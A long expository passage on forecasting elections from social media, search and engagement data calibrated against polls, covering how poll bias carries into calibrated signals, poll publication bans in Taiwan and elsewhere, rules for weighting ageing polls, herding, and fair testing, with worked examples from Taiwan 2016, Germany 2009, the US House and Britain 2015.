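The tweets evidently contained some information about where the poll average was heading. However, the comparison leaves out the most obvious baseline, assuming that next week's average will be the same as today's. An average of many polls moves slowly, so this baseline could be hard to beat.

Twitter can also be ahead of a poll average without being ahead of voters. Pollsters take several days to interview people, and an average mixes the newest polls with older ones. If the interviews are a week old on average, Twitter could lead the poll average by seven days while showing only what voters already thought. Bovet and colleagues mention these delays but do not separate them from a real lead. A researcher could do so by dating each poll by its interviews and comparing it with tweets from the same days.

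Tweets and polls might also have moved together because both measured enthusiasm. Clinton's Twitter share rose mainly when more of her supporters posted, for example during the conventions and debates, while the number of Trump supporters posting was steadier. If a good week made Clinton's supporters more willing to tweet and to answer pollsters, both series would rise even if she gained no votes. Bovet and colleagues treat their finding as a warning that the polls may have had the same problem as Twitter.

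### Training a model on polls

Researchers can also use polls to identify which online behaviour matters. *Predicting and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter Textual Data* (Beauchamp, 2017) combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 US presidential campaign with over 100 million political tweets. For each state and day, Beauchamp measured how often people used each of thousands of words, then looked for words whose use rose and fell with the polls. Because there were more words than polls, many would match by chance, so he used a form of regression that limits the words' influence. He could then estimate support on days without a poll and in states that pollsters had neglected.

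*Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (O'Connell, 2016) reports that the tweets came from 24 states between 1 September and election day. The method tracked changes in the polls, could estimate the next day's polls before their release, and picked the right winner in all but two states. Predicting the next day's polls is a useful test because the model had not used them. The number of correct winners is much less informative, because only two states nationwide voted for a different party in 2012 than in 2008, and repeating the 2008 winners would have done at least as well. It would be better to compare the model's error in each state's vote share with that of the latest poll there.

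Beauchamp's method predicted polls especially well around the debates, when it detected a surge towards Mitt Romney and then away from him. But much of that surge probably came from Republicans becoming keener to answer pollsters after Obama's poor first debate. A model trained on polls will reproduce such a swing whether or not anyone has changed their vote.

*Machine learning for nowcasting elections in Latin America* (Brito, 2021) used engagement with the candidates' own posts instead of words. The engagement measures came from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and were of the kind that Brito and Adeodato had found to correlate with votes. Brito trained a set of neural networks, which can fit curved relationships as well as straight ones, to predict poll shares from these measures, using 195 polls from presidential campaigns in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. He then averaged the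 networks' predictions of the final vote. Brito and Adeodato (2023) also present the method in *Machine learning for predicting elections in Latin America*.

Brito describes the final predictions as competitive with polls or better. *Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023), which concerns a Mexican election, calls the results for Argentina, Brazil and Colombia successful but leaves Mexico out of the list. It also argues against combining platforms, on the grounds that doing so adds uncertainty.

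A model trained on polls can beat them because each poll has a sampling error of a point or two, and fitting the model to 50 polls averages much of that error away. An ordinary polling average does the same without any social media data, so the model should have to beat that average before its accuracy is credited to engagement. The 195 polls are also spread over four countries, which leaves only about 49 per country to train on, and all of them lead up to just four election results.

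In *Election Vote Share Prediction using a Sentiment-based Fusion of Twitter Data*, Kassraie, Modirshanechi and Aghajan had even less data for the 2016 US election. They predicted weekly poll results from about 300,000 tweets, Google searches for 26 groups of keywords, and the previous week's poll shares. They reduced these inputs to 20 variables, but six months of campaigning gave them only about 26 weeks of data. With nearly as many variables as weeks, a model can fit past polls closely and still predict later ones poorly.

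The model predicted 47% for Clinton and 40% for Trump, who won 48.0% and 45.9%. The researchers emphasise that the Clinton prediction was only a point off. But the two predictions add up to 87%, presumably because the training polls included undecided voters. If we count only the two main candidates, the model predicted 54.0% for Clinton and she won 51.1%, so her original figure looks accurate mainly because the undecided voters had lowered it.

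Training on polls seems to work better than counting tweets. *A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based On Social Media Data* finds that the most common approach, based on the volume and sentiment of tweets, has had little success, while regressions trained on polls have done better. This is to be expected, because polls are usually closer to the result than tweets are. Adding outside data to tweet counts is not enough to match polls, either. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) lists one such forecast, by Sang and Bos, that was 29% worse than the polls.

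Comparing models with polls consistently would help researchers. Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026) reviewed 80 studies published between 2020 and 2025 in *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts* and found no standard procedure for validating forecasts. A third of the studies concerned the United States, where polls are plentiful and calibration is least needed.

### How the polls' bias gets into the signal

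Calibration replaces the online signal's bias with that of the polls. If polls overstate a candidate's share by 3 points and an online signal understates it by 2, averaging them partly cancels the errors. Once calibrated against those polls, the signal will also be 3 points too high, and so will any weighted average of the two.

In symbols, let the true share be x and the polls' bias be β. Then

poll = x + β + e

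calibrated signal = x + β + u,

where e and u are random errors. A weighted average of the two has a bias of β for any weights that add up to 1. The close match between the two sources can also mislead the forecaster, because it looks like independent confirmation but is a result of the fitting.

Random error causes a similar problem when the forecaster calibrates a signal with a single poll and then averages the two. Suppose the poll has a typical random error of 1.5 points, and the signal contains this error plus 1 point of its own noise. If the forecaster treats the two as independent, the usual formula gives the average a typical error of 1.15 points. The actual figure is 1.55, slightly worse than the poll alone, because both contain the poll's error.

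Forecasters can avoid this in several ways. A filter can allow for the correlation between the two errors, as the Taiwanese filter did for errors among its online signals. The forecaster could also calibrate the signal with one set of polls and combine it with another, which avoids counting random errors twice but not a bias that all pollsters share. Or the forecaster could start from the latest poll and use the signal only to estimate how much support has changed since then. This uses each poll once and doesn't rely on the signal to measure the level of support.

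None of these removes the polls' bias. Before the first round of Turkey's presidential election in May 2023, many polls put the challenger, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, ahead of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but Erdoğan finished 4.6 points ahead. Bozanta, Bayrak and Basar (2023), in *Prediction of the 2023 Turkish Presidential Election Results Using Social Media Data*, combined polls with counts of social media interactions and trained a separate model for each candidate. Any model trained on polls that had the wrong candidate in the lead would tend to reproduce that error, however well it tracked the campaign on Facebook or Instagram.

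### Filling the gaps between polls

Calibration is most useful when the polls are good but infrequent, because the online signal can suggest when a change measured by the polls took place. Suppose A has 40% in one poll and 44% in another two weeks later. Without other information, a forecaster would guess that A had 42% midway between them. If A's online share jumped from 50% to 54% after a debate on the third day and stayed there, the correction factors from the first example would put A at about 44% from that day on.

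Taiwan bans publishing polls in the last ten days of a campaign, so forecasters get no new published polls before the vote. They could calibrate likes and searches against the last published polls and then track those signals until the vote. The 30-day averages that Xie and colleagues used would be too slow, because ten days after a lasting change they would show only a third of it. A 7-day average would show the full change but, judging by the German searches, would also make many passing events look like changes in support.

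Estimating support in a place with no polls is harder than estimating it between polls in the same place. The forecaster has to assume that online behaviour relates to support in the same way in places with and without polls. Pollsters concentrate on close contests, so a model fitted to polls from Ohio and Florida might be unreliable in a state where one party always wins. The forecaster can test the assumption by leaving out all the polls from one state, predicting them from the other states, and repeating this for each state.

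Applying a calibration from one country to another is riskier. In Erokhin's data, vote shares rose more steeply with search shares in Africa than in Europe. The difference may be due to chance, but a forecaster with no local polls could not find out. Cerina and Duch's method for Twitter users provides estimates for states without their own polls, but correcting for how they found those users still requires an outside figure for the overall vote.

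Beauchamp hopes to use tweets for questions that pollsters rarely or never ask, such as what people think of local candidates or city services. Even a rough estimate could be useful for these questions, because there is often no other. But a model still has to be trained on some polls. A city could commission one good survey of its services each year and use online data to track opinion in between. This would cost much less than monthly surveys, and each new survey would show how far the calibration had drifted.

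## Deciding how much weight polls deserve as election day nears

A poll loses value as it ages because people can change their minds after the interview. Late in a campaign, a forecaster with a two-week-old poll and fresh online signals must decide how much weight to give the poll. Xie and colleagues followed an online-only forecast and an online-offline forecast, which used polls for voters over 50, through the final fortnight in Taiwan.

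### The two Taiwanese forecasts in the final fortnight

At the start of the fortnight, the online-offline forecast was closer to the result than the online-only forecast, but its advantage faded as the vote approached. The published article, *Big data would not lie*, charts both errors day by day but gives no numbers. The only numbers are in the preprint's supplement, where the researchers describe the online-offline errors as greater than those of the online-only forecast, "which range from 0.23% to 3.07%".

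That sentence seems to contradict the chart, and it is unclear which forecast and which days the range covers. The range is best read as the online-offline errors just before the vote. If it covered the whole fortnight, the online-offline forecast would never have missed by more than 3.07 points. The researchers could then hardly have called its errors greater, because the online-only forecast missed by up to 4.58 points a week before the vote.

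On this reading the two accounts agree, and the polls improved the forecast at first but made it slightly worse at the end. If the forecast shares added up to 100%, the three errors were 0.23, 2.84 and 3.07 points, an average of 2.0, compared with 1.7 for the online-only forecast on the last day.

Xie and colleagues attribute this pattern to polls responding too slowly to new information. But it could arise even if the polls missed nothing. The researchers kept using each poll's figures until the next poll, so part of the online-offline forecast stayed fixed while the rest moved. Suppose online signals made up 55% of the forecast, as in the earlier worked example, and the largest errors always concerned the same candidate and had the same sign.

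| Largest error, in points | One week before | One day before |
|---|---|---|
| Online-only forecast | 4.58 | 2.59 |
| Online part of the online-offline forecast (55%) | 2.52 | 1.42 |
| Poll part, unchanged | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Online-offline forecast | 4.17 | 3.07 |

In this example, the online-offline forecast loses its lead because the online estimate improves, not because the polls get worse. Polls make up 45% of the forecast, so it reflects only part of that improvement.

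Fresh polls also show little sign that opinion changed much before the last day. Tsai's support in the TVBS polls barely moved in the first half of January, so a newer poll would probably have put her about where an older one did. The online estimate, which relied on 30-day averages, may simply have taken until mid-January to catch up.

### How the researchers measured the flag incident

On the night before the vote, a video appeared in which the singer Chou Tzu-yu apologised for displaying Taiwan's flag. She also declared that there was only one China, which many Taiwanese found humiliating. Broadcasters in mainland China had already cancelled her appearances. Xie and colleagues used three steps to estimate a 3.66-point gain for Tsai.

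They first looked for days with unusually many tweets about a candidate. A day qualified if the count exceeded

n̄ + t × s/√m,

where n̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the daily counts over the previous m days, and t is a cut-off from the t-distribution. This threshold is low, because it is based on the margin of error of the average and not on the normal range of a single day. With m = 30 and the usual 5% level, a day only 0.37 standard deviations above average qualifies. If the counts followed a bell curve, about a third of ordinary days would pass.

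The researchers then picked 30 words typical of that day's tweets and searched for them in the five days before and after. The first and last days with a match marked the start and end of the event. After dropping single-day events, they had 21 left, eight for Tsai, seven for Chu and six for Soong.

Finally, they fitted a regression for each candidate:

estimate today = a + b × estimate yesterday + Σ γ(j) × D(j, k) + error.

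D(j, k) is 1 if day k falls within event j and 0 otherwise, so γ(j) is the average extra movement per day during the event. For the flag incident, γ was 3.66 points for Tsai, −2.62 for Chu and −0.55 for Soong. If these were changes in vote share, they would sum to zero, but they sum to 0.49.

The regression explains the Kalman filter's estimate, not votes. Nobody measured voting intentions just before and just after the video, so 3.66 points is only how far the online estimate moved. That movement would include the effect of anything else that changed the signals on 15 and 16 January, such as the final rallies. The comments on Tsai's page include congratulations on being elected, so some of the movement may even come from likes and searches made on 16 January after the count, in response to her victory.

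Tsai's window covers two days, which at 3.66 points each would add up to 7.3, but it looks as if only one day entered the calculation. The standard error of her coefficient is 0.57 points, close to the regression's typical error for a single day (0.55), while a two-day average should have a standard error nearer 0.4. If only one day was included, the jump is even harder to attribute to the video, because one day makes up only a thirtieth of each signal.

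Daily averages also make it hard to compare events. Xie and colleagues report that the November 2015 meeting between the Chinese and Taiwanese presidents, Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou, reduced Tsai's share by an average of 0.55 points a day. The event's window lasted seven days, so the total would be 3.9 points, about as much as the flag incident. That figure is doubtful because the filter had been running for only a few days, and the choice of starting shares could still change Tsai's estimate by more than 5 points until mid-November. The coefficient was also not significant at the 5% level.

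Other estimates of the flag incident's effect are smaller. Xie and colleagues cite a sociologist, Xiao Xinhuang, who told the BBC that the video may have added one or two points to Tsai's share. They also cite a TVBS poll released four days after the election, which suggested that about 500,000 people who had not planned to vote might have turned out because of the incident. If all of them voted for Tsai, they raised her share from 54.3% to 56.1%. In a Taiwan Think Tank survey, 11.4% of respondents said that the incident had influenced them in the presidential election, but this does not mean that they switched candidates.

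Whatever its true size, the incident is a poor reason to give polls less weight in general. No pollster could have interviewed a proper sample between the video and the opening of the polling stations, and the online-only forecast made the day before could barely have reflected the video either.

### What publication bans do to a forecast

A forecaster in Taiwan could not have used a fresh poll anyway, because of the ten-day ban. Taiwan Today's *CEC gears up for 2020 presidential and legislative elections* (2019) reports that the ban for the election of 11 January 2020 ran from midnight on 1 January until 4 p.m. on election day. It applied to the general public as well as to candidates, parties, pollsters and the media. By the same count, the 2016 ban began on 6 January. Focus Taiwan reports that the rule also covered the recall votes of July 2025.

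TISR, whose polls the online-offline forecast used, polled every 15 days. Its last legally published poll must therefore have come out between about 22 December and 5 January, making it 10 to 24 days old on the eve of the vote. Xie and colleagues collected polls up to election day, so they may have included some that were published only after the ban. In that case, nobody outside the polling companies could have made the same forecast at the time.

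Publishing such a forecast might also have been illegal. Taiwan News reported in 2024 that anyone who cited poll data in the last ten days before the election could be fined NT$100,000 to NT$1 million (about US$3,200 to US$32,000), and parties and candidates up to twice that. A forecast that relies on polls for nearly half of its figures arguably cites them. The law is less clear about a forecast based only on online behaviour, but the election commission interprets polling broadly. According to Taipei Times (2023), it applies the disclosure rules for polls to online mock votes and videos of street interviews.

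Taiwan's major pollsters keep polling during the ban on publication, and parties, journalists and many academics know the results, according to a column published by PORI, a Hong Kong polling institute. The public gets a rush of polls just before the ban begins. In 2024, each party released its internal polls and the media published more than a dozen others (Taipei Times, 2024). Parties have a reason to publish only the internal polls that favour them, so a forecaster should be wary of giving these as much weight as the others.

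Other countries ban the publication of polls for shorter or longer periods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a ban of fifteen days in Italy but only election day and the day before in France, where the ban lasted a week until 2002. In India, a 48-hour silence applies to opinion polls only if the authorities treat them as election matter, and a separate rule covers exit polls.

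### Why polls usually improve towards the vote

Polls generally become more accurate as an election approaches because new ones replace old ones. If a ban stops new polls from being published, the polls a forecaster has can instead become less accurate as they go out of date.

Jennings and Wlezien found that polls improve more in presidential elections than in legislative ones as election day nears. Their mean absolute error fell from 5.9 points 200 days before the vote to 2.7 in the final week in presidential elections, and from 3.3 to 1.8 in legislative elections. Taiwan is not among the 45 countries they studied, but the presidential figures are the better comparison. Against those figures, the online-only forecast was slightly worse than a typical poll average a week before the vote, with an error of 3.1 points, and clearly better on the last day, with an error of 1.7. Jennings and Wlezien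 caution that publication bans may have affected their results.

These figures also give a rough idea of how fast opinion moves. If errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, or 7.4 points at 200 days and 3.4 in the final week. The variance therefore falls by about 43 in a little under 200 days, or 0.22 per day, as it would if opinion followed a random walk with daily steps of just under half a point. The true steps are probably smaller, because having more polls late in a campaign also reduces the error.

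Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, use a random walk to separate real changes in opinion from polling errors. If opinion takes a step with standard deviation γ each day, a poll taken t days before the vote has the variance

V(t) = τ² + t × γ²

around the result plus any polling bias, where τ is the poll's own random error. They fitted this model to US state polls for presidential elections from 2004 to 2020 and Senate elections from 1992 to 2020. An earlier model, by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, allowed opinion to change only in a straight line, and its estimates of bias were about 10% too extreme for presidential elections and 25% for Senate elections.

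Florida in 2016 shows how a forecaster can mistake a change in opinion for bias in the polls. Support shifted towards Trump late in the campaign, and polls taken very close to the vote were fairly accurate. In a model that assumes stable opinion or a steady trend, adding older polls makes the evidence that the polls were biased towards Clinton appear stronger and stronger. Tierney and Volfovsky's model avoids this by giving older polls less weight. Likewise, a December poll in Taiwan could have measured opinion accurately at the time and still differed from the election result.

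Recent elections confirm that late polls can be accurate and still biased. Tighe, in *AAPOR Releases Report Evaluating 2024 Election Polling*, reports that US polls were more accurate in 2024 than in previous election years but again underestimated Republican support. *A Moving Target?*, which uses British polls and an updated version of Jennings and Wlezien's data, finds that a substantial part of the variation in polling error is between elections. A forecaster can reduce the error due to a poll's age by waiting for a newer one, but in a bad year for polls the newer one will probably be wrong too.

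### A rule for weighting an ageing poll

The same formula can tell a forecaster how much weight to give an old poll. Suppose that a poll has a typical error of 3 points when it is new, including the bias a forecaster should expect, and that opinion drifts by 0.5 points a day. After 14 days its variance is

3² + 14 × 0.5² = 9 + 3.5 = 12.5,

a typical error of 3.5 points. If an online estimate has an independent error with standard deviation E, the combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the poll a weight of

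E² / (E² + V).

With E = 4, the poll gets 16/(16 + 12.5) = 56% of the weight. With E = 2, it gets 4/(4 + 12.5) = 24%.

| Age of the poll | Typical error of the poll | Weight if the online error is 4 points | Weight if it is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3.0 | 64% | 31% |
| 7 days | 3.3 | 60% | 27% |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 56% | 24% |
| 28 days | 4.0 | 50% | 20% |

The poll's weight depends far more on the accuracy of the online estimate than on the poll's age. Four weeks of ageing reduce the weight by 11 to 14 points, while halving the online error cuts it by more than half. This supports the view that the polls lost their advantage in Taiwan mainly because the online estimate improved.

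A publication ban only slightly reduces the weight polls deserve when opinion moves slowly. On election day, the newest published poll is at least 2 days old in France and 11 in Taiwan. With a 4-point online error and slow drift in opinion, a 2-day-old poll deserves a weight of 63% and an 11-day-old poll 58%. If opinion drifts by a full point a day, the weights fall to 59% and 44%.

It is hard to decide how much weight polls deserve because nobody knows the online forecast's error before the vote. In Taiwan, the online-only forecast became much more accurate over the last month, but this could only be calculated afterwards. Past elections may not help much. In Germany, Google searches alone beat the latest poll at nearly every distance from the vote in 2017 but at none in 2021.

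A cautious guess limits the damage. The next table combines the 14-day-old poll with an online estimate whose error the forecaster may have misjudged.

| Online error the forecaster assumes | Weight on the poll | Error of the forecast if the online error is really 2 points | If it is really 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 24% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 points | 42% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 points | 56% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

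Assuming 3 points adds only 0.1 to 0.2 points of error whether the true figure is 2 or 4, while assuming 2 when it is 4, or 4 when it is 2, adds about half a point.

### Late deciders

Even a perfect poll taken two days before the vote misses people who decide on the last day. In the United States, too few voters seem to decide that late to explain the recent polling errors. According to exit polls cited by Research World's *The US Pre-Election Polls*, 4% of voters in 2024 decided in the last three days, and they favoured Trump over Harris by 47% to 41%. Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again* reports that no more than 7% of voters decided in the final week, and that those who decided earlier in that week favoured Trump by 54% to 42%.

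Together, these two groups added about 0.6 points to Trump's lead (4% of 6 points plus 3% of 12). The national polls understated his lead by 3.1 points, so late decisions account for about a fifth of the error, assuming that pollsters had treated these voters as evenly split. Brookings concludes that most of the Trump voters the polls missed had supported him all along.

Late decisions may have mattered more in Taiwan, where many voters were still undecided two days before the vote and some of Soong's supporters probably abandoned him. The rule above does not allow for voters abandoning a candidate, because a random walk is as likely to go up as down. A forecaster who expects this has to lower that candidate's share separately, whatever weight the poll gets.

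### Pollsters who copy one another

Late polls can also look more reliable than they are if pollsters adjust their results to match everyone else's, a practice known as herding. Pollsters have a reason to do this, because their reputations suffer more when they are the only ones who are wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites the inquiry into Britain's 2015 general election, which found evidence of herding in the final polls.

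The book also describes eleven exit polls from India's 2024 general election. On average they missed the governing alliance's result by 73 seats but differed from one another by only about 22. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so neither outdated answers nor late deciders can explain this shared error. The error does not prove herding either, because voters who refuse to talk to one exit pollster may refuse them all.

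Experts disagree about whether pollsters herded in the 2024 US election, when polls of the swing states were strikingly similar. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) found no evidence of herding in its tests. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* argues that pollsters have become reluctant to publish unusual results, and that this made their polls look more accurate. Weighting by past vote can also make polls more alike without any copying, so similar results alone cannot show whether pollsters herded.

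The weight that polls deserve depends more on the size of their shared error than on its cause. If ten independent polls are 14 days old and each has a 3-point error, their average has a variance of 0.9 + 3.5 = 4.4, or a typical error of 2.1 points. The 3.5 is drift in opinion since the polls were taken, and averaging does not reduce it because all ten polls predate the same two weeks. If each poll's 3-point error includes a shared error of 2 points, the variance rises to 4 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 8, and the typical error to 2.8 points. When combined with an online estimate that has a 4-point error, the poll average would then deserve 67% of the weight instead of 78%. A forecaster who judged the polls by how closely they agreed would miss the shared error and give them too much weight.

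### When a late poll adds value

A late poll can improve a forecast even if it is less accurate than the online estimate, provided that the two do not make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the poll deserves a positive weight only when

ρ < E/√V.

If the 14-day-old poll has an error of 3.54 points and the online estimate has an error of 2 points, the limit for the correlation between their errors is 2/3.54 = 0.57. Above that, the poll adds nothing to a simple weighted average. A high correlation is quite possible, since both sources tend to over-represent graduates and people who follow politics.

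Giving a poll too much weight can make the forecast worse than using the online estimate alone. If the two errors are independent, this happens once the poll's weight exceeds twice the ideal. If the online error were 2 points, a forecaster who always gave polls 45% of the weight would gain almost nothing from a 14-day-old poll and lose slightly from a 20-day-old one. A fixed weight is safer when the online estimate is poor, because the ideal weight for the poll is then higher.

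Polls are most useful for the voters whom online data describe worst. Suppose a new poll has a typical error of 4 points within each age group, and the online estimate has an error of 3 points for people under 50 and 8 points for older people. Once the poll is 14 days old, it should get 32% of the weight for the younger group and 77% for the older one. Xie and colleagues in effect gave polls 0% for the younger group and 100% for the older one. That was reasonable for older voters, but it discarded the polls' information about younger ones. They also kept the weights fixed throughout the final fortnight, although the newest published TISR poll was at least ten days old by the eve of the vote.

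## Testing the combined forecast against simple alternatives

Collecting and combining online signals takes months, while averaging the latest polls takes minutes and looking up the previous result takes even less time. The extra work is worthwhile only if it makes the forecast more accurate. Researchers who already know how the election turned out can easily convince themselves that it does, so the test has to start before the vote.

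### How to run a fair test

The forecaster first writes down every choice that could affect the forecast: the signals, the search terms, the number of days to average over, the weight on polls and the parties to include. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, asks researchers to justify the period they choose and any party they leave out. A rule such as "every candidate on the ballot" works better than a list of names, because it still applies if someone joins the race late.

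The forecaster then publishes the code and the forecast before the vote. Where a ban on publishing polls makes this risky, as in Taiwan, the forecaster could instead publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the forecast file, and release the file after the vote. Changing a single digit in the file would change the hash, so readers could check that they had the original.

On the day of the combined forecast, the forecaster also records the average of the latest polls and each party's share at the previous election. Comparing an online forecast from the eve of the vote with polls from a month earlier would give it an unfair advantage. It also helps to run the same model without the online signals, because a model that uses polls, economic data and likes could beat the poll average even if the likes contributed nothing. Gayo-Avello describes a comparison of this kind by Livne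 and colleagues, who predicted the winners of US races in 2010. Their model was right in 81.5% of cases without Twitter data and 83.8% with the candidates' tweets.

After the vote, the forecaster can express the improvement as a proportion:

skill = 1 − (average error of the combined forecast / average error of the alternative).

If the combined forecast misses by 1.5 points and the polls by 1.8, the skill is 0.17, so the combined forecast's error is 17% smaller than the polls' error. Negative skill means the polls alone would have been more accurate.

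Each forecast also needs a range, such as one that should contain the result nine times out of ten. About 45 of 50 vote shares should then fall inside their ranges. If only 30 do, the forecaster has been overconfident, even if the average error is small.

Finally, the forecaster repeats the test in other elections without changing the method.

### What one election can show

Suppose that, over many three-candidate elections, a combined forecast has an average absolute error of 1.5 points per candidate and the polls have one of 1.8. Because the three candidates' errors in each election add up to zero, the largest is 1.5 times the average in absolute size. The largest error per election therefore averages 2.25 points for the combined forecast and 2.7 for the polls.

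A small shift in the vote can reverse that order. If the combined forecast put Tsai's share 2.25 points too high and the polls put it 2.7 points too low, the combined forecast would be more accurate. Had her share been a quarter of a point lower, the errors would have been 2.5 and 2.45 points, and the polls would have been more accurate. In Taiwan in 2016, a quarter of a point was about 31,000 of 12.3 million votes.

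If the errors follow a bell curve and the two forecasts err independently, the worse forecast will come closer to the result in about two elections out of five. A researcher would need about 130 elections to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A combined forecast that includes polls will tend to miss when the polls do, which reduces the number of elections needed. If the average errors of the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.8, about 30 would be enough.

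On the eve of Taiwan's 2016 presidential election, the forecast based only on online behaviour had an average error of roughly 1.7 points, and the forecast that also used polls had an average error of roughly 2.0 points. Such a small difference in one election cannot show whether adding polls made the forecast better or worse, and Taiwan has directly elected its president only eight times. Researchers can get more data from other countries or from the districts within one election, but districts share many of the same errors, so 300 districts provide far less evidence than 300 elections.

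### The dispute over Germany's 2009 election

In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Tumasjan and colleagues counted tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009 that mentioned the parties in the German parliament or their politicians. Each party's share of the mentions differed from its share of the vote in the 27 September election by an average of 1.65 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the number of tweets alone reflected voters' preferences and came close to traditional polls. Their paper started the research on predicting elections by counting tweets.

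Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, objected that the result depended on arbitrary choices. Gayo-Avello reports that the error ranged from 1.51 to 3.34 points when Jungherr and colleagues tried other periods, and was 2.13 points when they counted tweets up to election day. The choice of parties mattered much more. When they included every party that stood, the method wrongly predicted that the Pirate Party would win. The Pirates won 2% of the vote, about 850,000 votes, according to Quack and Dobusch (2009) in *Pirate parties transnational mobilization and German elections*.

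Leaving out a party whose share of mentions far exceeds its share of the vote removes its own error and the errors it causes in the other parties' shares. Suppose the tweet shares of six parties match their vote shares perfectly, and a seventh party has 2% of the vote but 20% of all mentions. Adding the seventh party makes its own share 18 points too high and the other six shares 18 points too low in total. The average error rises from zero to 36/7, or about 5.1 points.

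Tumasjan and colleagues replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012). According to Gayo-Avello's summary, they now described Twitter data as a complement to polls, not a replacement, and said the prediction method had not been their main contribution. He was not persuaded, and pointed out that their original paper's title begins "Predicting Elections with Twitter".

The original choice of parties had some justification, since a forecaster could have announced in advance that only parties in parliament would be included. In every period that Jungherr and colleagues tried, tweet counts for the established parties had a smaller error than the 3.75 points from repeating the previous election's shares. But a forecaster who excludes new parties cannot notice when one is about to do well.

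The method failed a better test at the next election, in 2013, when the FDP had slightly more keyword mentions than the CDU but only a seventh of the CDU's votes. Both parties were already in parliament, so leaving out newcomers would not have helped.

Choices made after the vote can mislead even honest researchers. Suppose a method misses by 3 points on average in a three-candidate race, and a researcher tries four versions with independent errors. The best of the four will typically miss by about 1.5 points. Real versions use much of the same data, so the improvement would be smaller, but reporting only the best one still makes the method look better than it is.

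### Twitter forecasts and the previous result

Gayo-Avello collected the published attempts to predict elections from Twitter and found that all of them were made after the vote. He compared their average errors with the error from assuming that the previous election's result would repeat.

| Election | Previous result | Tweet counts | Sentiment of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.9 | 15.9 | 13.1, or 11.6 after weighting by age |
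| Germany, 2009 | 3.8 | 1.5 to 3.3 | |
| US Congress, 2010 (six races) | 8.9 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.7, trained partly on polls |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.4 | 5.2 | |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2.0, adjusted using polls |

Tweet counts forecast the vote better than the previous election's result did in three of the six cases. Sentiment analysis, which scores tweets as positive or negative, did so in three of four, but in two of those three, Ireland and the Netherlands, the researchers also used polls. Sentiment analysis without polls beat the previous result only in the six US races of 2010.

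In *How Not To Predict Elections* (2011), Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello studied six congressional races. Tweet counts and sentiment analysis each picked the right winner in only three, and they concluded that the published Twitter methods were no better than chance. They suggested incumbency as the benchmark, because sitting members of Congress win re-election about nine times out of ten.

Whether a method predicts the right winner is a poor measure of how accurately it forecasts vote shares. In Kentucky, tweet counts gave the right winner but an average error of 39.6 points, while in California sentiment analysis gave the wrong winner with an error of 6.3 points.

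Misread tweets do not cancel out across a large sample when the errors are much more common for one candidate than for the other, though supporters of sentiment analysis had hoped they would. Gayo-Avello found such an imbalance by testing the method on Twitter users who had declared their 2008 vote under a special hashtag. When the method classified someone as an Obama voter, it was right 88.8% of the time, but when it classified someone as a McCain voter, it was right only 17.7% of the time.

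The table probably flatters Twitter, because researchers are less likely to write up failures and journals are less likely to publish them.

### Huberty's forecasts for the US House

*Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media* (Huberty, 2013) came much closer to a fair test. Huberty trained a model on about 260,000 tweets that mentioned candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2010, to find pairs of words that were associated with Democratic or Republican victories. Before the 2012 election, he released his code and published daily forecasts.

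The alternative was to predict that the incumbent side would win each district. The table shows the percentage of districts each method predicted correctly.

| Election and party holding the seat | Districts | Huberty's model | Incumbent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Democrats | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, Republicans | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012, Democrats | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, Republicans | 189 | 90% | 91% |
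| 2012, new seats without an incumbent | 21 | 67% | |

The model was right in 91% of districts with an incumbent in 2010, compared with 79% for the simple rule. In 2012, the model was right in 88% of these districts and the simple rule in 91%.

For the 2010 figures, Huberty checked the model on data that he had not used for training, which is the standard precaution against fitting noise. But those data came from the same election, so they could not show whether the words would mean the same thing in 2012. Many of the model's most important terms, such as "Rep" before a candidate's name, indicated who held the seat. Others concerned the political issues of 2010. Incumbency still predicted the winner in 2012, but the adjustments for political issues no longer helped.

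Huberty published his forecasts in advance, but a programming error spoiled those for the last several days, and he had to recreate them from the raw data. He also tested tweet counts and sentiment scores in both years, and these too predicted no better than incumbency in 2012.

### Two forecasts for Britain in 2015

Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *140 Characters to Victory?*, forecast the British general election of 7 May 2015 from 13.9 million tweets. They calculated the forecast on 9 March and dated their paper the day before the vote. They used software to score each tweet for positive and negative emotion, and dropped the clearly negative ones. They then added up the positive scores for each party and its leader, and used each party's share of the total as its predicted vote share.

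*Forecasting the 2015 General Election with Internet Big Data* (MacDonald and Mao, 2016) combined online data with polls. MacDonald and Mao used newspaper reports to pick topics such as tax and immigration, then collected Google searches and Wikipedia page views for each. Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts each party's support from the recent poll ratings of all the parties and recent interest in each topic. They tried adding tweets but found no significant effect. A BBC programme broadcast their first two forecasts, on 28 April and 6 May.

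The table compares the vote shares for five parties. The average error covers these five only.

| Forecast | Latest data | Conservative | Labour | Liberal Democrat | UKIP | Green | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous result | 2010 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
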